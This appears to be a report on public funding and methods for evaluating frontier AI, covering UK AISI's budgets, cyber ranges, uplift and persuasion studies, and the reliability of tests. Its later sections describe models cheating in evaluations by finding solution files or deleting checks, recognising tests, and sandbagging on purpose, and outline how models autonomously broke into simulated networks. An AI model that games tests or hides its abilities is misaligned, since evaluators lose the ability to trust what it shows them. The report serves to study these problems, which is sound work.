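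Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a high-risk research agency, meant for ideas that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. The Spending Review gave it at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, after £800 million for its first five, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that started in 2024 and funds mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, mostly in universities and small research groups. They want to build a "gatekeeper" for AI systems used in settings such as power grids. People would first write a mathematical model of the setting and a precise statement of what must not happen there. The gatekeeper would then let the AI act only if there was a proof that, according to the model, the chance of a forbidden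 outcome stays below an agreed limit.

The difficulty is writing a model of the world accurate enough for such a proof to mean anything. A conventional grant committee might reasonably have turned the idea down, but ARIA can start the work and move the money elsewhere if it fails. Its chair described this in the 2025–26 accounts as good stewardship.

ARIA's founders took much of their inspiration from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA sometimes offers prizes. Between 2023 and 2025, its AI Cyber Challenge gave $29.5 million to teams building systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Team Atlanta, a group led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize. Only part of this work counts as research on frontier AI risk, because the teams were mainly building tools for defenders, but the contest gave DARPA good evidence of what the models of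 the time could do.

Research councils fund basic science by having other scientists review proposals, which is slow but reaches many universities and trains doctoral students. In the US, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The first awards, in 2023, gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. This is a tiny share of the NSF's spending on AI, which NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts at over $700 million a year. That total covers fundamental research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of its economic effects. Britain's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years from 2026. People sometimes quote such totals as if governments were spending them on safety.

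When officials already know which test they need, a contract is usually the simplest way to get it. In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with its evaluations. It split the work into six lots, covering chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory in California, leads the group that won the chemical and biological lot. The Office's own small team could hardly have covered all six subjects. But under a contract the buyer gets only what it specified, and it may lose the expertise when the contract ends.

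Finally, governments can give researchers computing time instead of money. AISI has priority access to British public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, including Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. That figure is the price of the machines, which AISI shares with scientists in every other field. In the US, academics can apply to a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, to use computers and models that agencies and companies provide. Without this kind of support, a university group can examine small models but can't afford many experiments on large ones.

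Canada combines several of these channels. In 2024 its government gave the country's institute C$50 million over five years, and CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs a grant programme with C$27 million of that money. Through CIFAR, the institute paid for four Canadian researchers to join the Alignment Project, two of them at Amii, an Alberta research institute (Amii, 2026). This is a cheap way for a small institute to use AISI's existing selection process.

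| Programme | Sum | In US dollars, roughly | Date or period | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, annual funding | £66m a year | $89m | Current in 2026 | Its own staff, computing and grants |
| AISI, Spending Review | £240m | $322m | April 2026 to March 2030 | As above |
| AISI, extra Budget money | £120m | $161m | Announced October 2026; no period given | AISI, for testing, research and standards |
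| Alignment Project | £27m, partly private | $36m | July 2025 to February 2026 | 60 projects worldwide |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | £4m in the first phase | $5m | Announced 2024 | 20 projects |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | $7m | Opened March 2025 | Universities and nonprofits, £50,000 to £200,000 each |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59m | $79m | From 2024, over several years | Universities and small research groups |
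| CAISSI | Up to $10m a year | $10m | 2024 budget | Its own staff and testing |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m, partly private | $20m | First awards 2023 | 11 university projects in the first round |
| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5m in prizes | $29.5m | 2023 to 2025 | Competing teams |
| EU AI Office evaluation contracts | €9.08m | $11m | Tender of 2025 | Outside laboratories and consultancies |
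| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | $36m | Five years from 2024 | The institute and CIFAR's grant holders |

Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because AISI's grants come partly out of its annual budget, and ARIA and the Canadian institute both put money into the Alignment Project.

### What the £500 million buys

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the autumn Budget had added £500 million for a mixture of purposes: tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for public services such as hospitals and schools. The itemised list in Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, shows how little of this is testing:

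- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £120 million for AISI;
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
- £60 million for cyber defences that use AI;
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls;
- £24 million for the cyber security of public services.

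These items total £479 million, presumably rounded to £500 million. AISI's share is a quarter. Some of that will go on technical standards, so testing will get less than a quarter, but the Treasury has not split the amount between the two. AISI's share excludes the agentic security unit, whose job is closer to that of an emergency service than a laboratory. One could argue for including the unit, which would bring the share to a third.

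The rest of the money will not help anyone find out what next year's models can do, though it may well be worth spending. Better cyber security makes a hospital safer no matter who attacks it or what tools they use.

The biosecurity laboratory also has up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is providing in cash. Credits cost the companies less to provide than their list price, because the companies already have the computers and models. Even so, a public laboratory that gets most of its nominal resources from two developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

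### Compared with the companies

OpenAI reportedly spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or $37 million a day. AISI's annual funding would cover about two and a half days of that spending.

The comparison is a bit unfair, because the company spent most of its money on building models, and testing a model costs far less than training one. A better comparison would be with what developers spend on safety research, but they do not publish figures comparable to AISI's. The gap matters mainly for computing power, which both sides need in large amounts to run agents through long tasks, and for hiring, because both want the same few hundred people.

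### Pay and recruitment

AISI has advertised technical jobs with total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000, combining a civil service salary with a special allowance for technical skills. This is high for the British civil service, but leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, often with shares on top. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff by £200,000 each to compete would cost £20 million a year before employer taxes, nearly a third of the institute's annual funding. CAISI has much the same problem, because American federal pay scales stop just short of $200,000 for most staff.

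Despite this, AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bringing top technical people into government among the institute's main achievements. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at OpenAI. The institute offers recruits early access to unreleased models from competing companies, which no single developer can match, along with a large computing allowance and a chance to influence ministers. Leung is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Some recruits presumably accept the lower pay because they think the work is important, as people do in the intelligence services.

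Hiring speed matters almost as much as salary. An ordinary civil service competition can take months, by which time a good engineer will have accepted another job. AISI's founders set it up to work like a start-up within government, and the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, has supported its urgent and specialist recruitment. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) also described a new team for recruiting leading AI specialists into government.

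Grants are another way round the pay scales, because a Stanford professor who would never join the British civil service may still accept a grant to do research for Britain. But grants take up staff time, since AISI has to review the applications and advise the winners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and argue that it should not overstretch them by becoming a research funder. They want it to help set priorities and lend its experts to ARIA instead. This seems right for large programmes on general topics, but less convincing for alignment, where AISI's own researchers are among the few people able to judge the proposals.

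With the extra £120 million, AISI can buy computing or place contracts within weeks, but finding and vetting another 50 good researchers could take a year or more.

### Should the developers pay?

When AISI finds a weakness in a company's safeguards before release, the company gets a valuable service for free. Carmakers pay for their own crash tests and drug companies for their own trials, so it is odd that taxpayers fund part of the safety work of such large businesses. Worse, free public testing may encourage developers to do less themselves.

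There is little evidence that the subsidy is large. Replacing everything AISI does for a developer would cost the company a tiny fraction of its research budget. Some of the work also has no commercial use to the developer, such as briefing ministers or discovering that all the leading models share a weakness. The objection is stronger for routine checks of a new model before its release, because they mainly benefit one company and their cost rises with the number of models it chooses to launch.

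American drug regulation shows how AI companies could pay. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help fund the review of their products. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and the typical review time fell from over two years to about one.

A drawback of this arrangement is that Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for its decisions. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The same concern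 applies to AI, where developers would be paying for tests and would want the results before launch.

A more basic obstacle to charging developers is that they give AISI their models voluntarily. The FDA can charge a fee because nobody may sell a new drug in the US without its approval. If AISI charged developers, some might stop sharing their models, and AISI would lose access that is worth much more than the fee. Charging for tests therefore only works once a law requires the tests.

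A levy avoids part of this problem, because every large developer would pay it whether or not it submitted a model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already covers its costs by charging the firms it regulates. An AI levy would be modest. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with sales of £20 billion would pay £20 million, so three or four companies of that size could cover AISI's current budget. Parliament would still have to pass a law, but the law would not need to give AISI any power over the companies' models.

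The European Union has tried something similar with online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay the European Commission an annual fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting them because the Commission had laid down the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. Basing the fee on net income would cause more trouble with AI, because a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars in 2025.

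Any such charge creates some dependence on the companies that pay it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would contribute a large part of the budget, and the officials who spend the money would worry if one threatened to leave the country or cut back there. Setting payments by formula helps, because companies then can't adjust what they pay according to whether they like the results. The White House Accord's auditors lack even this protection, because each company chooses and pays its own.

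Public funding also makes a research body dependent, in this case on ministers. Coe (2026) explains in *The Budget* that the Budget that gave AISI £120 million also cut departments' capital budgets, which in Britain include research, by a further 1% in each of the three years to 2030 to help pay for defence. Coe expects the department that inherited most of DSIT's science budget to lose around £1 billion over four years. Most of that department's capital spending goes to UK Research and Innovation. AISI did well in that Budget, which came a few months after AI agents had broken into other people's computers, but the Treasury may be less generous after a year without such incidents.

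## What do government scientists measure, and how?

Government scientists mostly measure how well a model does a task that might lead to harm, and how much better people do such a task when a model helps them. To test a model by itself, they give it short automated tasks or have it attack a cyber range, a practice computer network. To test its effect on people, they run experiments with volunteers.

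### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's short hacking tasks make a good example, because the institute has published more about them than about its tests in biology.

Government scientists start with a possible harm, such as an attack that cuts off a city's electricity. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber team would ask the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) how such an attack might go, and then break it into steps: get into the company's network, move from one computer to another, gain an administrator's privileges, and interfere with the equipment. A model that can do the step where most attackers get stuck could increase the risk much more than one that writes convincing scam emails, which criminals can already do themselves. In its 2025 plan, AISI therefore set out to learn which capabilities are the bottlenecks.

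Next the team builds tasks that need those capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the current suite of 96 tasks, in areas such as cryptography, finding flaws in software and attacking websites. A computer has to be able to check the answers, or testing each new model would take someone weeks. Many security exercises make this possible by hiding a piece of text that can be read only after breaking in, so a model passes if it produces the text.

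AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them, because a score of 60% means little unless we know how hard the tasks are for people. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons with older models, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Timing skilled people as they attempt the tasks gives a better baseline, but it is expensive because a hard task can take a professional days. In 2025, AISI still listed calibration against human performance as future work.

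The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can. They give it the software that a human attacker would have, write instructions that suit it and set a limit on how many tokens, or fragments of text about three quarters of a word long, it may read and write. An attacker can raise this limit without any skill by paying for more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, for which AISI's researchers tested seven models on two cyber ranges, reports that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

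Automated tests still tend to miss a model's strongest capabilities, so AISI also does what it calls expert probing. Security and AI specialists work with the model to see how little human help it needs to finish a task. This is closer to how a capable attacker would behave, but it is slower and harder to repeat.

Evaluators can score a model by its average success rate or by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The average is a better guide to whether a business could rely on the model, while the chance of at least one success is a better guide to what an attacker could do if they can retry without risk.

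Finally, the testers report how uncertain the result is. Suppose a model solves 42 of the 70 tasks, or 60%. Those tasks are a sample of all the ones AISI might have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 70, or about 0.059. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 49% to 71%. With only the eight expert tasks, a score of 50% would have an interval of very roughly 15% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use.

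Repeating the same tasks does not remove this uncertainty, which comes from having so few tasks. Repetition does help with the other source of error, which is that a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves a good deal of computation by running each test only until its estimate is precise enough.

### The 50% time horizon

Percentage scores on different sets of tasks are not comparable, and they can barely rise once the best models get close to 100%. Researchers have therefore started to measure models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

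To estimate it, researchers collect tasks that take skilled people anything from a few minutes to many hours, and have the model attempt them all. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The logarithm on the left is natural. When t equals H, the right side is zero, so p is one half.

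Suppose a hypothetical model has a four-hour horizon and a b of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the right side is 1.2 and the model succeeds 77% of the time. On a 16-hour task it succeeds 23% of the time. An 80% success rate makes the left side log 4, or 1.39, which puts the task 2.3 doublings below the horizon, at about 48 minutes. So despite its four-hour horizon, this model is reasonably dependable only on tasks that take a person less than an hour. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, since it might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

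The best-known estimates come from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly on software tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's figures, in which the horizon of the most capable models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) from 2023 onwards.

AISI applies the same idea to hacking. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, still the latest edition, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months. By then, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Their success rate on AISI's tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

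By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold when doubling every eight months.

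Then two models released in the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, went well above even that trend. The Decoder reported that AISI could no longer say confidently by how much, because the models had solved nearly everything in the suite. When a model hardly ever fails, evaluators can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall, and its horizon could be two or twenty times as long as the longest task.

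The doubling time also depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on ordinary job tasks, estimates a doubling time of just 2.7 months but explains why readers should treat that figure with caution. Suppose a model improves enough in a month to raise its success rate on a task at its horizon from 50% to about 54%. With a b of 0.6, that rate of improvement doubles the horizon every four months. With a b of 0.3, meaning that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the same improvement doubles it every two months. The shorter doubling time would not mean that the model was improving faster at any particular job. The paper therefore favors tracking the change in success rates on tasks of a given length, which is easier to interpret.

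### Cyber ranges

A short task shows that a model can do one step of an attack, but not that it can combine thirty of them. For that, the model also has to remember what it has learned, choose where to go next and recover from mistakes. AISI began by adapting public security puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore started building its own networks.

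One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 computers and weak defences. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers can record how far a model got as well as whether it finished, so they can distinguish between two models that both fail. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, although AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed both ranges.

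AISI needed a harder range, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weaknesses that AISI planted for models to find. Its defences include encrypted internal traffic, separate machines for administrators and software that looks for attacks. Each AI agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research department's computers and gave them no further help.

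AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The table adds the numbers from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
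| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but with so few runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging the danger, because anyone who can afford $168 can probably afford to try again.

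The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them and building or repairing their own tools, according to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on the company's scale.

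AISI also lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is normal in capability tests, so the public versions should behave differently. No human defenders were watching. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The whole network was on the company's premises, while most real organisations now keep many of their systems in the cloud.

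AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which gave the models an easier starting position than it intended. This is more serious than the other caveats, because Zero Energy was supposed to be a network where nobody had left a way in. However, real networks also have many misconfigured settings, and AISI's engineers had spent five months trying to get these ones right. The results may also understate what the models could do. Zorz notes that AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve them.

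The test showed that a model can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help when nobody is there to stop it. It did not measure how the models would do against a bank with a security team on duty all night. AISI would need to include live defenders in the test range to measure that.

Running such tests can itself be dangerous. In the incident with Mythos 5, the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access and staff monitoring the runs as they happened. The internet limits make the tests somewhat less realistic, since an agent that cannot go online cannot look up what an attacker could.

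### The gap between open and closed models

AISI uses both kinds of cyber test to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Testers run an open model, find the leading closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two release dates. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
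|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

On the short tasks, each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

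The two figures in "four to seven months" come from different tests of GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models, and are not the bounds of a statistical interval. The lower figure comes from the short tasks and the upper one from the range. AISI puts less weight on the upper figure because it has only a few ranges. DeepSeek's result in the last row lies outside the estimate, which makes sense if the aim is to measure the best freely available model, since an attacker would presumably download that one. AISI also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

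In another July test, run jointly by Britain and the United States, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that one part of the test gave each model a known flaw and checked whether it could build a working attack from it. A hospital can't work out from the 44-point difference how long it has to prepare, but an estimate in months gives it a rough idea.

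That is the main reason a government wants the number. Until an open model matches the best closed one, defenders can use the closed one to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If the NCSC knows it has about five months, it can tell hospitals and water companies which repairs can't wait for next year's budget. Price also matters, because a cheap model lets an attacker try many more targets. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

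In July it was unclear whether open models would also match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but by December they had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published that month, found that a new version of Kimi did about as well on three harder ranges as a closed model from June. Its developer, Moonshot, had released it in October and published the weights in November, so the gap was four or five months, depending on the date used. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". That offers limited reassurance, because the frontier is moving fast and the models anyone can download are improving at the same rate.

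### Uplift studies

None of the tests so far involves a person who wants to do harm and doesn't know how. This person matters a great deal in biology, because a model cannot physically do the laboratory work, and somebody with poor technique may fail even with perfect instructions.

In an uplift study, researchers recruit volunteers who lack the relevant expertise and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use only the internet, and the other can use the internet and an AI model. Both groups get the same task, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may be younger, keener or better with computers than those who don't. The internet-only group shows what a determined person could find out without the model.

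Here is an example with invented figures. Fifty people attempt a task with only the internet, and 10 of them succeed. Another 50 have an AI model as well, and 18 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 36%, a difference of 16 percentage points. To get the standard error of the difference, work out p(1 − p)/n for each group, add the two together and take the square root:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) = 0.088

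Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 17 points either side, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 33 points. The model may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the number of people who succeed. A newspaper could report that the study "found no significant effect", but a minister would be wrong to conclude from this that the model is harmless, because the best estimate is still an increase of 16 points.

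With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 7 to 25 points, and we could be fairly confident that the model helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size, the researchers would need about 120 people per group. Recruiting 240 volunteers is easy enough for an afternoon of writing but very hard for weeks of supervised laboratory work. Developers will also have released better models by the time the laboratory study ends.

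Researchers can save money by grading written plans instead of laboratory work. The AI Security Institute planned such studies for criminal misuse, with experts writing the marking scheme. It has done something similar in biology. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found that non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet.

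This result is striking, but a ratio is hard to interpret without the starting success rate. A fivefold increase could be a rise from 10% to 50% or from 0.1% to 0.5%, and in the second case almost everyone still fails. A workable plan also doesn't show that the person who wrote it could carry it out.

A laboratory trial supports a more cautious conclusion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models in the summer of 2025 on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had the internet but no AI. Those percentages represent four or five people in each group, which is far too few to compare.

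The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little in the laboratory, but may not have helped at all. They almost certainly did not make success five times as likely.

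Both findings can be true. Chatbots are good at the parts of biology that involve reading and writing, but novices in a laboratory also fail for other reasons, such as contaminating their samples or running out of time. If that is right, results from written plans will tend to overstate the danger from beginners, though perhaps not from people who already have laboratory skills and lack only the knowledge. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, so a government that wants to know about those has to run the trial again.

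### Persuasion experiments

To find out whether a chatbot can change people's minds, researchers ask people what they think, let them talk to it and ask again. Because some people change their answers anyway, a comparison group answers the same questions without talking to the chatbot. The effects are usually small, so these experiments need many participants. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and their ratings typically differ from the average by about 30 points. With 500 people in each of two groups, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend almost 4 points either side. Narrowing that to half a point would take nearly 28,000 people per group, though researchers need fewer if they adjust for each person's initial answer.

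*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study by AISI and its academic partners published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers varied one thing at a time: the model's size, its instructions, any extra training in persuasion, and whether it knew anything about the person.

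Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each voter, which many people had worried about, added less than a percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. When the researchers combined everything that helped, the chatbot moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

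The researchers also had more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims checked, and found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of changes, around 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A developer that trains a chatbot to persuade people may therefore unintentionally train it to misinform them as well.

A 16-point shift is large, but it reflects what participants told researchers a few minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. A month later, about 40% of the effect remained in the conversations the team followed up. At home, many people would have ended the conversation after a couple of messages.

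The *Science* study also had no human baseline. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), another collaboration between AISI and Oxford, provided one in June. AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real, which addresses part of the objection to the earlier study, because someone who wants to please a researcher can move a slider on a screen for free, but donating takes their own money.

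## How far can the measurements be trusted?

A test can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a practice network may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little computing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats success in a test as a lower bound on what the model can do. In October 2024 AISI considered the science too young for its tests to certify that a model is safe.

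### Weak elicitation

Tests can understate a model's capabilities if they limit it to too few tokens. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, according to the technology news site DIGIT. AISI has since found that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

A fault in the way a model runs can also make it look weaker than it is. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes compress them to save money, or limit how much text they can take in, and the model then performs worse than it should. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large gap. (NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through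 which ten public institutes compare their methods.)

Testers usually address weak elicitation by trying many instructions and settings until the model does well. But if they try fifty prompts on the same questions and report the best score, that score is partly luck. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score.

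Splitting a small test this way makes the final score much less precise. With AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, the split would leave only 14 to 21 for the final score. The margin of error on a score of 60% would grow from about 11 percentage points either side to between 21 and 26.

### Leaked questions and cheating

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model could solve half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen any of them. If it has memorised the answers to 20, it will get those right along with half of the other 80, and score 60% instead of 50%. The extra ten points make the model look more capable than it is. A new model can also look better than an old one only because its training text included more of the answers.

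Evaluators can keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. As a compromise, Canada's institute has suggested that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold material that could help an attacker or end up in training data, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

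A model can also cheat during the test by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file that somebody left behind, or deleting a check it would otherwise fail. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can have another AI look for cheating in the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, but they need to check a sample by hand to know how well that AI detects cheating. Turning off internet access prevents some cheating.

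### Tasks that differ from the real harm

A model attacking one of AISI's early ranges was not penalized for setting off an alarm. A real intruder who does that may lose everything gained so far, so a fast and clumsy attack could do much better in the test than against a real bank. For this reason, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned to build ranges with active defenders, but Zero Energy still had none.

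Automatic scoring makes this problem worse. A computer can check whether a model has found a hidden piece of text, but it can't measure how long a hospital would have had to turn away patients. NAAIMES warns that automation pushes evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can mark. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement and combining automated tests with other kinds of test.

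Most evaluation research also focuses on models on their own, but people use them in products that may add a search engine, a memory and filters. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on the whole product, because that is where users encounter the risks. The additions could change a result in either direction, since tools make a model more capable and filters make it harder to misuse.

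### Models that recognise a test

Test networks tend to be tidier than real ones, with invented company names and no history, so a model may detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, a test of its propensities will make it look safer than it is. It might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a test of its capabilities would then underestimate them.

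Models can work out a surprising amount about where they are running. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and took some steps to hide whose it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The safety laboratory Apollo Research (2026) notes that recent frontier models have written in their reasoning that they were being tested, and thinks this could undermine the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires.

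Good results are hard to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. AISI tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But at least two of the models could tell such a test from real use, so they might not behave as well when a developer uses them internally.

The simplest remedy is to remove clues that a model is being tested and report how often its output mentions a possible test. This count can miss cases where the model internally represents that possibility but doesn't write it down. Evaluators can also look for signs in the model's internal activity, but they need deeper access than developers usually give them.

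AISI has tried to measure how well testers can catch sandbagging. In an exercise published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried ten methods of finding them. The second team couldn't reliably tell the sandbaggers from models that were simply weak. Training a sandbagger briefly on a correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

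### Too little time before release

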